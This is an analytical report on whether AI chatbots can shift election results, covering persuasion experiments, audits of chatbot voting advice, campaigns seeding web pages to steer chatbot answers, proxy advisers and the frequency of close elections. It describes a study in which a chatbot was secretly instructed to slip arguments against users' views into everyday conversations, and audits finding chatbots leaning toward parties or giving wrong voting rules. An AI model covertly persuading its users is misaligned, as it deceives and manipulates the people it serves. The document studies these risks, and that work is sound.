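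The campaign video's result suggests that survey experiments make any message look powerful. The video moved 13.5 percent of viewers on tuition fees, yet Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than 1 percentage point. People hold firmer views about candidates than about tuition fees, which explains some of the gap. But survey participants also watch the whole advertisement, hear no reply from the other side and answer questions straight afterwards. The same conditions make chatbots look more persuasive in experiments.

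Most of these results concern opinions stated in surveys, but elections depend on what people do. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues whose title gives its finding, *AI can persuade people to take political actions*. If chatbots can also persuade people to vote or stay home, they could change an election result without changing anyone's preference.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

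Velez and colleagues studied how a persuasive chatbot affects people who use it for their own purposes. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled on a chatbot platform they had built to resemble commercial ones. It offered web search, voice conversations and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks everyone used the ordinary version, to get used to the assistant.

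The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but during the final survey they talked once with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The model's hidden instruction was to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty and, at most once per conversation, add one or two sentences making its case as a natural continuation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians on both the left and right have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. They measured opinions with an index of three questions, including one on whether the government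 should pay every adult about $1,500 a month.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on a five-point answer scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to above 64 percent of it, and a shift of 0.034 moves them above 51 percent. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show the effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

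For the last row, the researchers treated the question about $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal and counted neutral answers as votes against. The estimated effect is 1 point, but the data are compatible with no effect and with one of almost 4 points. The evidence for any effect comes from the more precise index, whose interval only just reaches zero. The researchers detected no effect in seven weekly surveys during the experiment and saw no sign that one was building up.

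Of the 3,160 people, 2,566 answered the final survey. The response rate was about 81 percent in all three groups, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison. The participants were more politically engaged than voters in general. About 84 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent of registered voters in the three states.

### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

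Hidden persuasion works only if the message reaches people and they accept it, and Velez and colleagues had trouble with both. Their chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Arguments against basic income were especially hard to introduce. People who received them had an average of 1.8 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 3.0 for people who received arguments in favour.

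The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden instruction. A factor of two arose because the hidden instruction often failed to deliver its message, and the other factor of five because the message was less persuasive when it did arrive. The researchers separated the two by estimating the effect on people who heard the intended argument. The instruction raised the share of people who heard it at least once by 51 percentage points, so they divided the average effect by 0.51. This gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who heard the argument, assuming that the instruction did not affect anyone else.

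More exposure didn't make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

The models could persuade people in a test before the launch, in which 1,000 people each had one conversation about basic income or an unrelated subject. The persuasive conversations moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The models had much less opportunity to persuade in the hidden version. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version, and they appeared while the user was trying to do something else.

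Timing may also have increased the open conversation's effect, since people answered the questions immediately after it. The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among users whose chatbot had an opening to raise basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose chatbot had one in the seven days before it. An effect that faded quickly would explain this difference, but people who had recently talked about money or work may differ from the rest in other ways.

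Users might notice if a company made its chatbot argue harder or more often. Even the restrained instruction made people slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the others during the experiment. The openly persuasive chatbot seemed far more biased, by 1.28 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly by changing a chatbot's instructions alone.

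Velez and colleagues warn that the experiment could overstate or understate the effect of hidden persuasion in practice. Some features probably made such persuasion easier: few people had firm views on the subject, and the researchers' payments and suggested topics created more openings than ordinary use would. They expect smaller effects on a more polarising issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may have made the measured effect too small. The instruction was deliberately gentle, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could, or have the chatbot draw on biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks and knew they might encounter persuasive information. A chatbot that someone has used for years may have more influence. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect as small as theirs could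 matter in a close election.

### How many people ask chatbots about elections

In a survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). About half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose, so most users were not asking about the elections, or did not remember doing so. Those who did ask mainly wanted to learn about candidates and check facts.

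Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, or 25 conversations, users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. The true share may be lower, because EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes that figure as the upper end of Anthropic's confidence interval.

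The sample came from the last full week of September. On Election Day, 3 November, about 10 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections was about ten times as high as in September.

The September figure of 0.5 percent is a share of conversations, so it is compatible with Pew's 8 percent of adults if many people ask about elections once or twice. At the September rate, someone who held ten conversations a week would ask about elections roughly once in 20 weeks.

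The share also depends on what counts as political and whose conversations researchers examine. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* finds that politics makes up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude, and that only 3 percent of those political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20 percent. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, in which political questions made up 5 to 18 percent of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Those users, too, asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

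People are more likely to want help deciding when they know little about the choice. Anthropic found that requests for help in weighing options or choosing were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for better-known contests. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said the same. One of them, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. The large shift on the Massachusetts ballot measure suggests that a persuasive conversation would also have the most effect in these contests. But these voters chose to ask for help, and none of the studies above measured whether the answers changed their votes.

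Some of the influence may only strengthen existing opinions. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that supports the way a user already leans, leaving the user more confident without having learned much. Greater confidence changes vote shares only if it makes people more likely to vote.

Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77 percent of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes, nearly ten times the share who asked chatbots about the elections. A summary of a few sentences is closer to the passing mentions in the basic-income experiment than to a long conversation, so its effect on each reader is probably small. But if summaries on a political subject leaned the same way for everyone, their wide reach would partly make up for the small effect.

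### From effect and reach to a population shift

Three cases suggest how large the population shift could be. Each combines a reach, either Pew's 8 percent or the roughly 50 percent of adults who use chatbots at all, with an effect from the yes-or-no vote on basic income, which hidden persuasion shifted by 1 point and open persuasion by 21 points.

| Case | Reach | Average effect | Population shift |
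|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion of people who ask about elections | 8% | 1 point | 0.08 points |
| Hidden persuasion of all chatbot users | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| One open conversation for people who ask about elections | 8% | 21 points | 1.7 points |

The 0.08-point case assumes that every chatbot people consult about the elections has a hidden instruction to favour the same side, and that a vote for a candidate is as easy to shift as an opinion on basic income. It also assumes that people who ask about elections get the same exposure as the average participant in the experiment. They may get more, because a chatbot can more easily raise politics with someone who is already discussing it. But people who seek out political conversations are often the hardest to persuade.

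The experiment's 1-point effect was an average over everyone in the hidden-instruction group, whatever they talked about, so it should be applied to all chatbot users. This gives an overall shift of 0.5 points, but only if all the main chatbot companies push in the same direction and their customers hold about as many conversations as the paid participants did.

The 1.7-point estimate assumes that everyone who asks about the elections has a sustained conversation with a chatbot that openly argues against their view, stays to the end, and then votes accordingly. Very few people seem to have such conversations by choice, so this is a high estimate for persuasion at the current scale of use. It is not a strict limit, because hidden persuasion with an effect of 3.7 points, the top of its confidence interval, and a reach of 50 percent would give a shift of about 1.9 points.

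All three cases probably overstate what one side could gain. In the experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, so every participant could move toward the chatbot's side. In an evenly split electorate, a chatbot that promoted one candidate would have about half its conversations with people who already supported that candidate. It could make them more likely to vote but couldn't win them over, so the shifts would be roughly halved. They would shrink further if different chatbots favoured different sides. The figures also assume that chatbot users are as likely to vote as anyone else.

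Voters who switch sides change the margin by twice as much as the vote share, so shifts of 0.08 and 1.7 points in vote share change the margin by about 0.16 and 3.4 points. In an even race with 3 points of shared uncertainty, the smaller shift would raise a side's chance of winning from 50 to about 51 percent, and the larger would raise it to about 71 percent. This calculation does not estimate how often real elections are that close.

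### Fading and distrust

A conversation affects an election only if its effect lasts until the person votes. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' experiment remained a month later. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after their experiment but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

They did measure how the effect faded in a side test during the early weeks on their platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was 0.101, or 60 percent of the original. Both estimates are uncertain, so the difference between a third and 60 percent may reflect chance, the subject or the extra week.

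At these rates, the upper-case effect of 1.7 points would shrink to about 1.0 points after three weeks or 0.6 points after a month. The effects of conversations on Election Day, when Claude users asked about elections most often, have almost no time to fade. Fading also matters less with early voting, because a person who votes soon after a conversation cannot take the vote back when the effect wears off.

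People also resist a chatbot that they think favours the other party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. In a three-round conversation, ChatGPT tried to persuade each of them of the view that most academic economists hold. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

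On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger warning thus reduced persuasion by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent), and the milder one reduced it by 23 percent. A more general notice, that chatbots may have biases which their developers try to correct, reduced it less. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more in the conversation.

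If the same reduction held for candidates, telling voters that a chatbot is biased would lower the upper estimate from 1.7 to about 1.2 points, leaving most of the persuasive effect.

Such a warning can also work when it is false. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned towards Republican sources and told Republicans the opposite, and the difference between the parties' responses was not statistically significant. Of the people who saw no warning, 34 percent gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger warning. A campaign could therefore use the same accusation to discredit a chatbot that gives accurate answers.

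## Do AI influences on many people add up or cancel out?

The estimates of population shift above assumed that every chatbot pushes in the same direction. If chatbots push in different directions, a lot of persuasion can leave the result unchanged. Suppose AI conversations lead 200,000 people in an electorate of 10 million to switch sides. If each is equally likely to switch in either direction, the changes largely cancel out. If 52.5 percent switch to the same side, that side gains a net 10,000 voters, or 0.1 percentage points of the electorate.

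### Rival campaigns with the same tools

Both sides in an election can use AI to persuade voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 paper, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations and found that the AI systems were more persuasive. If one campaign had such a system and its opponent relied on human staff, the campaign with AI would gain an advantage. If both had one, each would win over some of the other's supporters, and the gains would largely offset each other.

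*Polarization by Design* (2025) models how political elites would use persuasion that takes few resources. When two rival elites compete, both have a reason to keep opinion near the majority threshold, because it is easy to shift the majority from there. They also have to consider that a highly polarised society is easy for the rival to win back. Competing persuasion may therefore cancel out overall and still leave the electorate closely divided, which is when a small remaining lean has the most effect on the outcome.

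Voters also discount messages they know are meant to persuade them. In an experiment on 60 policy issues, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a persuasive chatbot shifted attitudes by about 13 points, whether or not a notice told participants they were talking to an AI. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and practices, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The experiment could not show whether such a notice would discourage people from starting a conversation.

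Discounting makes each campaign's effect smaller, but two equally strong opposing campaigns cancel out only if voters discount them equally. Suppose each would shift 1 point of the electorate, and voters recognise only one of them as a campaign. If recognition halves its effect, the other campaign gains a net half point. This gives campaigns a reason to hide where a message comes from. Voters also don't discount an assistant that leans to one side unintentionally, because it has no persuasive intent to disclose.

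Distrust of the assistant may also differ by party. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that, among participants who had seen no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If that belief weakens persuasion as the researchers' warnings did, a chatbot that argued equally well for both parties would win over more Democrats than Republicans.

### Two equal campaigns and a 0.1-point lean

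Suppose candidates A and B would each get 5 million votes in an electorate of 10 million. Each campaign's chatbot reaches 20 percent of voters and persuades 5 percent of them, or 1 percent of the electorate, to switch to its candidate. Ten percent of voters consult a popular assistant, which neither campaign controls, about the election. Its answers lean slightly towards A, so a net 1 in 100 of these voters switches to A.

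| Influence | Voters switched to A | Voters switched to B | Change in A's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's campaign | 100,000 | 0 | +1.0 points |
| B's campaign | 0 | 100,000 | −1.0 points |
| Assistant's lean | 10,000 | 0 | +0.1 points |
| Total | 110,000 | 100,000 | +0.1 points |

A wins by 5,010,000 votes to 4,990,000. The campaigns switched 20 times as many voters as the assistant did, but only the assistant's lean changed the result. Before the vote, other events could still move the electorate, so the lean adds only about 1.3 percentage points to A's chance of winning if the forecast has 3 points of shared uncertainty.

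Real campaigns are seldom so evenly matched. If B's chatbot were 10 percent more effective than A's, it would switch 110,000 voters and cancel the effect of the assistant's lean. But nobody knows in advance which campaign will do better, so a mismatch mostly makes the forecast less certain. An assistant's lean, however, may favour the same side in one contest after another until someone notices and corrects it.

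### What the assistants told voters in 2026

Whether such a lean exists depends on what the assistants tell people, which nobody can see directly because each answer goes to one user. Researchers therefore pose as voters. During the 2024 campaign, according to Fortune (2025), a team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. *Polistemics* (2026) points out that a standardised audit still doesn't exist, so each project chooses its own questions and definition of a good answer.

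The largest collection of chatbot answers from the 2026 midterms comes from Voting Monitor, a project of the news site Alaska News. From September, it put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok almost every day. In a typical question, an undecided voter names the issue they care about most and asks which candidate fits best. According to *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, the project had collected 274,931 answers by the start of November. On 42 percent of identical questions in the previous 30 days, at least one of the four chatbots named a different candidate from the others.

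All four chatbots agreed on the other 58 percent of questions, but that doesn't necessarily mean they lean toward one side. If a voter wants tighter immigration enforcement and every chatbot names the same candidate, the answer may reflect the candidates' positions, and a voter who wants looser enforcement could be given the other candidate. A chatbot can more easily tip the choice when the voter's priority fits either candidate. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) reports that the four almost always agreed on immigration enforcement and health care, but only about one time in five on the cost of living. In an October poll, 84 percent of voters called the cost of living one of the most important issues.

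In Texas, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini named the Democrat, James Talarico, in 222 of 230 answers about the cost of living, while Grok named the Republican, Ken Paxton, in 79 of 80. These strong, opposite leans would cancel only if about half of the Texans who asked used Grok and its answers were as persuasive as the others'. Across all six Senate races and every issue, Grok named the Republican 52 percent of the time, and the other three 40 to 43 percent.

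Voting Monitor also compared the chatbots' choices with the polls. The table gives the lead of one party's candidate over the other's in five Senate races.

| Senate race | Lead in the polls | Lead in the chatbots' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Democrat by 1.2 points | Republican by 12 |
| Iowa | Republican by 1.0 | Republican by 11 |
| Maine | Democrat by 0.7 | Republican by 12 |
| Michigan | Democrat by 1.8 | Democrat by 4.6 |
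| Ohio | Democrat by 4.6 | Democrat by 23 |

Across the five races, the chatbots' choices averaged only about 3 points more Republican than the polls, because Ohio and Michigan offset most of the difference in Alaska, Iowa and Maine. But each state elects its own senator, so a lean in Maine can be offset only by an opposite lean among Maine's voters.

The chatbots' choices depend on which issues Voting Monitor asked about, so a 12-point lead among those choices doesn't mean that chatbots shifted the vote by 12 points. Few voters ask chatbots for this kind of advice. According to Alaska News, about four in ten of the people who told Pew they used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions on how to vote, and they make up about 3 percent of US adults. If the people in Maine who wanted suggestions would otherwise have split as the polls did, and all of them had voted as the chatbots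 suggested, the Republican would have gained about 0.2 points of vote share.

To tell a lean from good advice, researchers need an independent standard of what the advice should have been. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, built one for Germany. They used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election, covering where each person stood on taxes and social spending, immigration and climate policy, and how much they cared about each issue. They had Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each voter from those answers alone. For comparison, they calculated which party was closest to each voter, using political scientists' ratings of the parties' positions and giving more weight to issues the voter cared about.

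Gemini and the calculation chose the same party for just under 70 percent of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, while the calculation matched about 19 percent with the AfD and 15 percent said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent under the calculation. Most of Gemini's mistakes were recommendations of another party on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the calculation matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

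Atkinson and Saproza cannot say why this happened. The AfD may appear more often in the training data, or the model may place the parties differently from the experts. Following Gemini's advice would still have brought the votes of just over half of the voters closer to their own views on the three issues, and voters with little interest in politics would have gained most. An assistant can therefore help most of its users and still shift the overall vote. If 3 percent of German voters resembled this sample and voted as Gemini suggested, the AfD would gain about 0.4 percentage points over the vote they reported, or 0.3 over the vote the calculation would have produced.

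How far such a lean spreads depends on how many people use the same product. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 62 percent said the same of Google Search (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Many of those searchers may see Google's AI summaries. Only 9 percent of voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress expected to use a chatbot, which limits chatbots' influence on the people who are easiest to sway.

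Assistants can also coordinate voters who already agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to help stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt, from reaching the final round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. If thousands of like-minded voters got the same answer and followed it, votes would move from Raman to Bass without anyone changing their political views.

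### Shared errors and shared sources

Some errors affect whether people can vote at all. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on voting rules in ten US states. Of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions, 29 percent were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12 percent could have seriously misled someone. The models handled false claims about election fraud and similar controversies much better, and none affirmed more than 4 percent of them. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or legal disputes, so the error rate is probably lower elsewhere.

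Both parties lose votes when people get wrong information about deadlines, but their vote shares barely change if it misleads their supporters at equal rates. In this audit, however, every model did worse in Spanish than in English. Overall, 55 percent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent of the English ones. In a state where Spanish-speaking voters favour one party, that party would lose more votes to these errors.

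Different assistants can also repeat the same mistake because they search the same web. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. Of these guides, 48 percent did not name the congressional district, and 22 percent of those that did named the wrong one. The reporters traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of them apparently written with AI. ChatGPT's error about Burke County, Georgia, came from the site of a man who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and who corrected the mistake once he knew about it.

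Concentration also makes errors easier to correct, because a change by one company reaches all of its users, whereas a false rumour has to be corrected person by person. After the Post contacted the companies, Amazon paused voter guides on its Alexa assistant, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT answered such requests.

People who want to influence an election can exploit the same dependence on sources. For the NPR article *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT less than two weeks before the midterms which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. It listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that looks like a local newspaper but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon belongs to a network of 37 sites that promote mostly Democrats, and NPR could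 not find out who runs them. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so what voters saw depended on which company's assistant they asked.

Candidates also openly try to change chatbots' answers. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot recommended his primary opponent because of her focus on small businesses. Lloyd then published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and when asked again, the chatbot favoured him. The page may not have caused the switch, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. But the research company Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia took only about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer.

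Lloyd had used CampSight, a tool from a progressive group that recruits young candidates. Its technology chief, Jordan Haines, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told the Times that the process is very hard to control because the models are so changeable.

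Republicans have received similar offers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, Reuters saw a proposal from the consultancy Visigent to the campaign of Mike Minogue, a candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent offered to create hundreds of pages designed for chatbots, pay for placements on websites that the models already cite, and adjust the content until the chatbots' answers matched the candidate's platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it accepted.

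If both parties are equally good at influencing what chatbots say, their efforts may cancel out, as rival advertisements do. They may not cancel out in small contests, because only one candidate may try. A state legislative primary has few voters and little news coverage, so a single web page can supply much of what a chatbot finds about the race.

### Proxy advisers in shareholder votes

Company shareholders have relied on shared advisers for decades, and researchers have measured the effect. Large investors such as mutual funds vote on directors, executive pay and other matters at thousands of companies. Many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that study each proposal. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 shareholder meetings, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026).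 *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) cites an estimate that ISS and its rival Glass Lewis together had 91 percent of the mutual fund business in 2021.

According to Boston College, executive pay packages get 93 percent of votes when ISS supports them and 69 percent when it opposes them. That gap does not prove that ISS changes votes, since it may object to packages that investors would have disliked anyway. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2016) compared companies that fell just on either side of a cut-off in ISS's voting guidelines in 2010 and 2011. These companies should be alike in other respects, but those on one side are more likely to get a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cut support for a pay package by 25 percentage points.

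Other estimates are much lower. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan accounted for other factors that matter to investors and concluded that an ISS recommendation shifts 6 to 10 percent of votes. They attribute much of ISS's influence to its gathering information that clients already consider important. Malenko and Shen's method handles hidden differences between companies better, but its result applies only to companies near the cut-off. In *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors*, Larcker and Tayan (2024) conclude that the size of the influence is not established. They also cite research in which ISS's opposition is associated with a 51 percent difference in support among institutional investors but only 2 percent among individual shareholders. We would expect this pattern if the effect came from sharing an adviser, though institutions may also have similar preferences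 to begin with.

Even the lowest of these ISS estimates is far larger than the 1-point effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. One likely reason is that investors pay for the advice and ask for a recommendation on each vote, so they are ready to follow it. Yet a 25-point drop often leaves the outcome unchanged. A pay package that would have had 93 percent support still passes with 68 percent. Under simple majority rule, a 25-point drop reverses the result only if support would otherwise have been between 50 and 75 percent. For a 10-point drop, the range is 50 to 60 percent.

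Large investors have begun to replace proxy advisers with AI. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business stopped using them for votes at US companies. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, 2026) describes the replacement, an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ that analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. According to Fortune (2026), JPMorgan was the first major asset manager to do this, and the move came days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate proxy advisers.

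If every large investor built its own system and the systems were truly different, a mistake by one would affect only that investor's votes, and mistakes in different directions could cancel. But several investors might build on the same language model and give it the same company reports, and then a lean in the model would again move many votes together. That lean would also be harder to notice, because investors can keep their systems' recommendations private, while ISS's often become public through the media or the side ISS supports. The estimates of ISS's influence all come from votes cast before this change, so they cannot show whether shareholders' votes have become more or less independent.

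## How often are elections decided by margins this small?

The persuasion experiments suggested population shifts of about 0.08, 0.5 or 1.7 points, which could reverse margins of up to about 0.16, 1 or 3.4 points. Races for American legislative seats rarely end that close, but national elections and referendums do more often.

### American legislative races

*The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2001) compiles the results of 56,613 contested races for the US House of Representatives and state legislatures.

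| | US House, 1898–1992 | State legislatures, 1968–1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested races | 16,577 | 40,036 |
| Median margin | 22% of votes | 25% of votes |
| Official ties | 0 | 2 |
| One-vote margins | 1 | 7 |
| Other close results | 304 within 500 votes | 996 within 100 votes |

The only one-vote result in the House came from New York in 1910, where the official count was 20,685 to 20,684. Even that margin was doubtful, because officials had made an arithmetic error that understated the winner's lead. Mulligan and Hunter read newspaper reports on all ten ties and one-vote wins, and found that only five survived later counts. In a 1978 North Dakota race, a second recount turned a one-vote win into a six-vote loss. Rhode Island settled a tie the same year by rerunning the election.

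One-vote margins become rarer as electorates grow. Only one of the state races that ended within four votes was in the largest third of races by number of voters. Electorate size matters much less for a shift that moves a fixed percentage of voters, because that percentage is more people in a larger electorate.

The number of races a small shift could reverse depends on how many end close to the line in percentage terms. Mulligan and Hunter's state data imply that the probability density of the vote share at one half is about 2, so about 2 percent of races end with a margin of less than 1 point. A shift of 0.08 points toward the same party everywhere would therefore reverse about one race in 600, a shift of 0.5 points one in 100, and a shift of 1.7 points one in 30. Averaged over all these races, a one-point shift raises the favoured party's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points,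 compared with 13 in an even race with 3 points of shared uncertainty.

In the House data, the most common margin is 4 or 5 points. Smaller margins are all about equally common, except that near-ties are rarer still. If parties always adjusted their programmes until they could win, results would cluster near a tie instead. Both data sets end more than 30 years ago, though, and today's districts may be more lopsided or less so.

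### National elections and referendums

Devauchelle, Szymczak and Nowakowski (2024), in *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections*, found an average winning margin of about 7.1 percent in 65 elections with more than 5 million voters. The margins roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. In such a distribution with that average, about 13 percent of elections would have a margin below 1 percent, and about 34 percent below 3 percent. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave a lower figure of nearly 25 percent for national elections with margins below 3 percent. In the American state races, only about 6 percent of margins are that small.

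Devauchelle and colleagues, who are physicists, explain the close results with a model in which people tend to agree with their neighbours but dislike whichever opinion the polls show to be ahead. Simulated voters became nearly unanimous without polls, but with polls they split into two camps of almost equal size, even when 90 percent had started on one side. If real voters behave like this, a shift that shows up in the polls would provoke some resistance that partly reversed it. But the model's fit with election results is weak evidence for its mechanism, because parties competing for voters in the middle could produce the same pattern.

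*Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections* (2024) presents a model of random voting that uses only turnout figures. The model correctly predicts the distribution of margins scaled by turnout in 32 countries with very different electoral systems.

The table lists some well-known close votes since 2016, using official counts. The last column gives the share of voters who would have had to switch sides to reverse the result.

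| Vote | Result | Margin in votes | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, president, 2021 | 50.1–49.9 | 44,000 | 0.1 points |
| Colombia, peace agreement, 2016 | 50.2–49.8 against | 54,000 | 0.2 points |
| Moldova, EU membership, 2024 | 50.4–49.6 in favour | 11,000 | 0.4 points |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 50.9–49.1 | 370,000 | 0.9 points |
| Brazil, president, 2022 | 50.9–49.1 | 2.1 million | 0.9 points |
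| Poland, president, 2020 | 51.0–49.0 | 422,000 | 1.0 points |
| United Kingdom, leaving the EU, 2016 | 51.9–48.1 in favour | 1.3 million | 1.9 points |

A shift of 0.08 points towards the losing side would have reversed none of these results. A shift of 0.5 points would have reversed the votes in Peru, Colombia and Moldova, and a shift of 1.7 points would have reversed every result except the British referendum.

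An even smaller shift would have changed the result of the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. If 269 of Bush's voters there had chosen Al Gore, Gore would have become president. A 0.08-point shift would have moved about 4,800 voters.

*Order-disorder-order transitions and winning margins' scaling in kinetic exchange opinion model* (2025) lists that election among five close US presidential contests of the past century, along with those of 1960, 1968, 1976 and 2004. In all five, the national margin was below 3 percent. But the national margin is a poor guide to how easily a small shift could have changed who became president, since Gore won more votes than Bush nationally but lost the election.

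### A close seat in a chamber that was not close

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st congressional district by 317 votes out of about 325,000, according to ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026). A hand recount had reduced his lead over the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, from 324 votes in the machine count. MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026) reports that the candidates challenged 152 ballots, which a state board will review on 8 December. Johnson would still be ahead if Finstad received all of them.

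If 159 of Johnson's voters had chosen Finstad instead, Finstad would have won by one vote. That is about one voter in 2,000. If 8 percent of the district's voters had asked chatbots about the election, and hidden persuasion had moved 1 in 100 of them from Johnson to Finstad, about 260 voters would have switched and Finstad would have won by about 200 votes.

This example depends on every assumption behind the 0.08-point estimate. If about half of the Minnesotans who asked a chatbot had already planned to vote for Finstad, only about 130 voters would have switched, and Johnson would still have won by about 57 votes.

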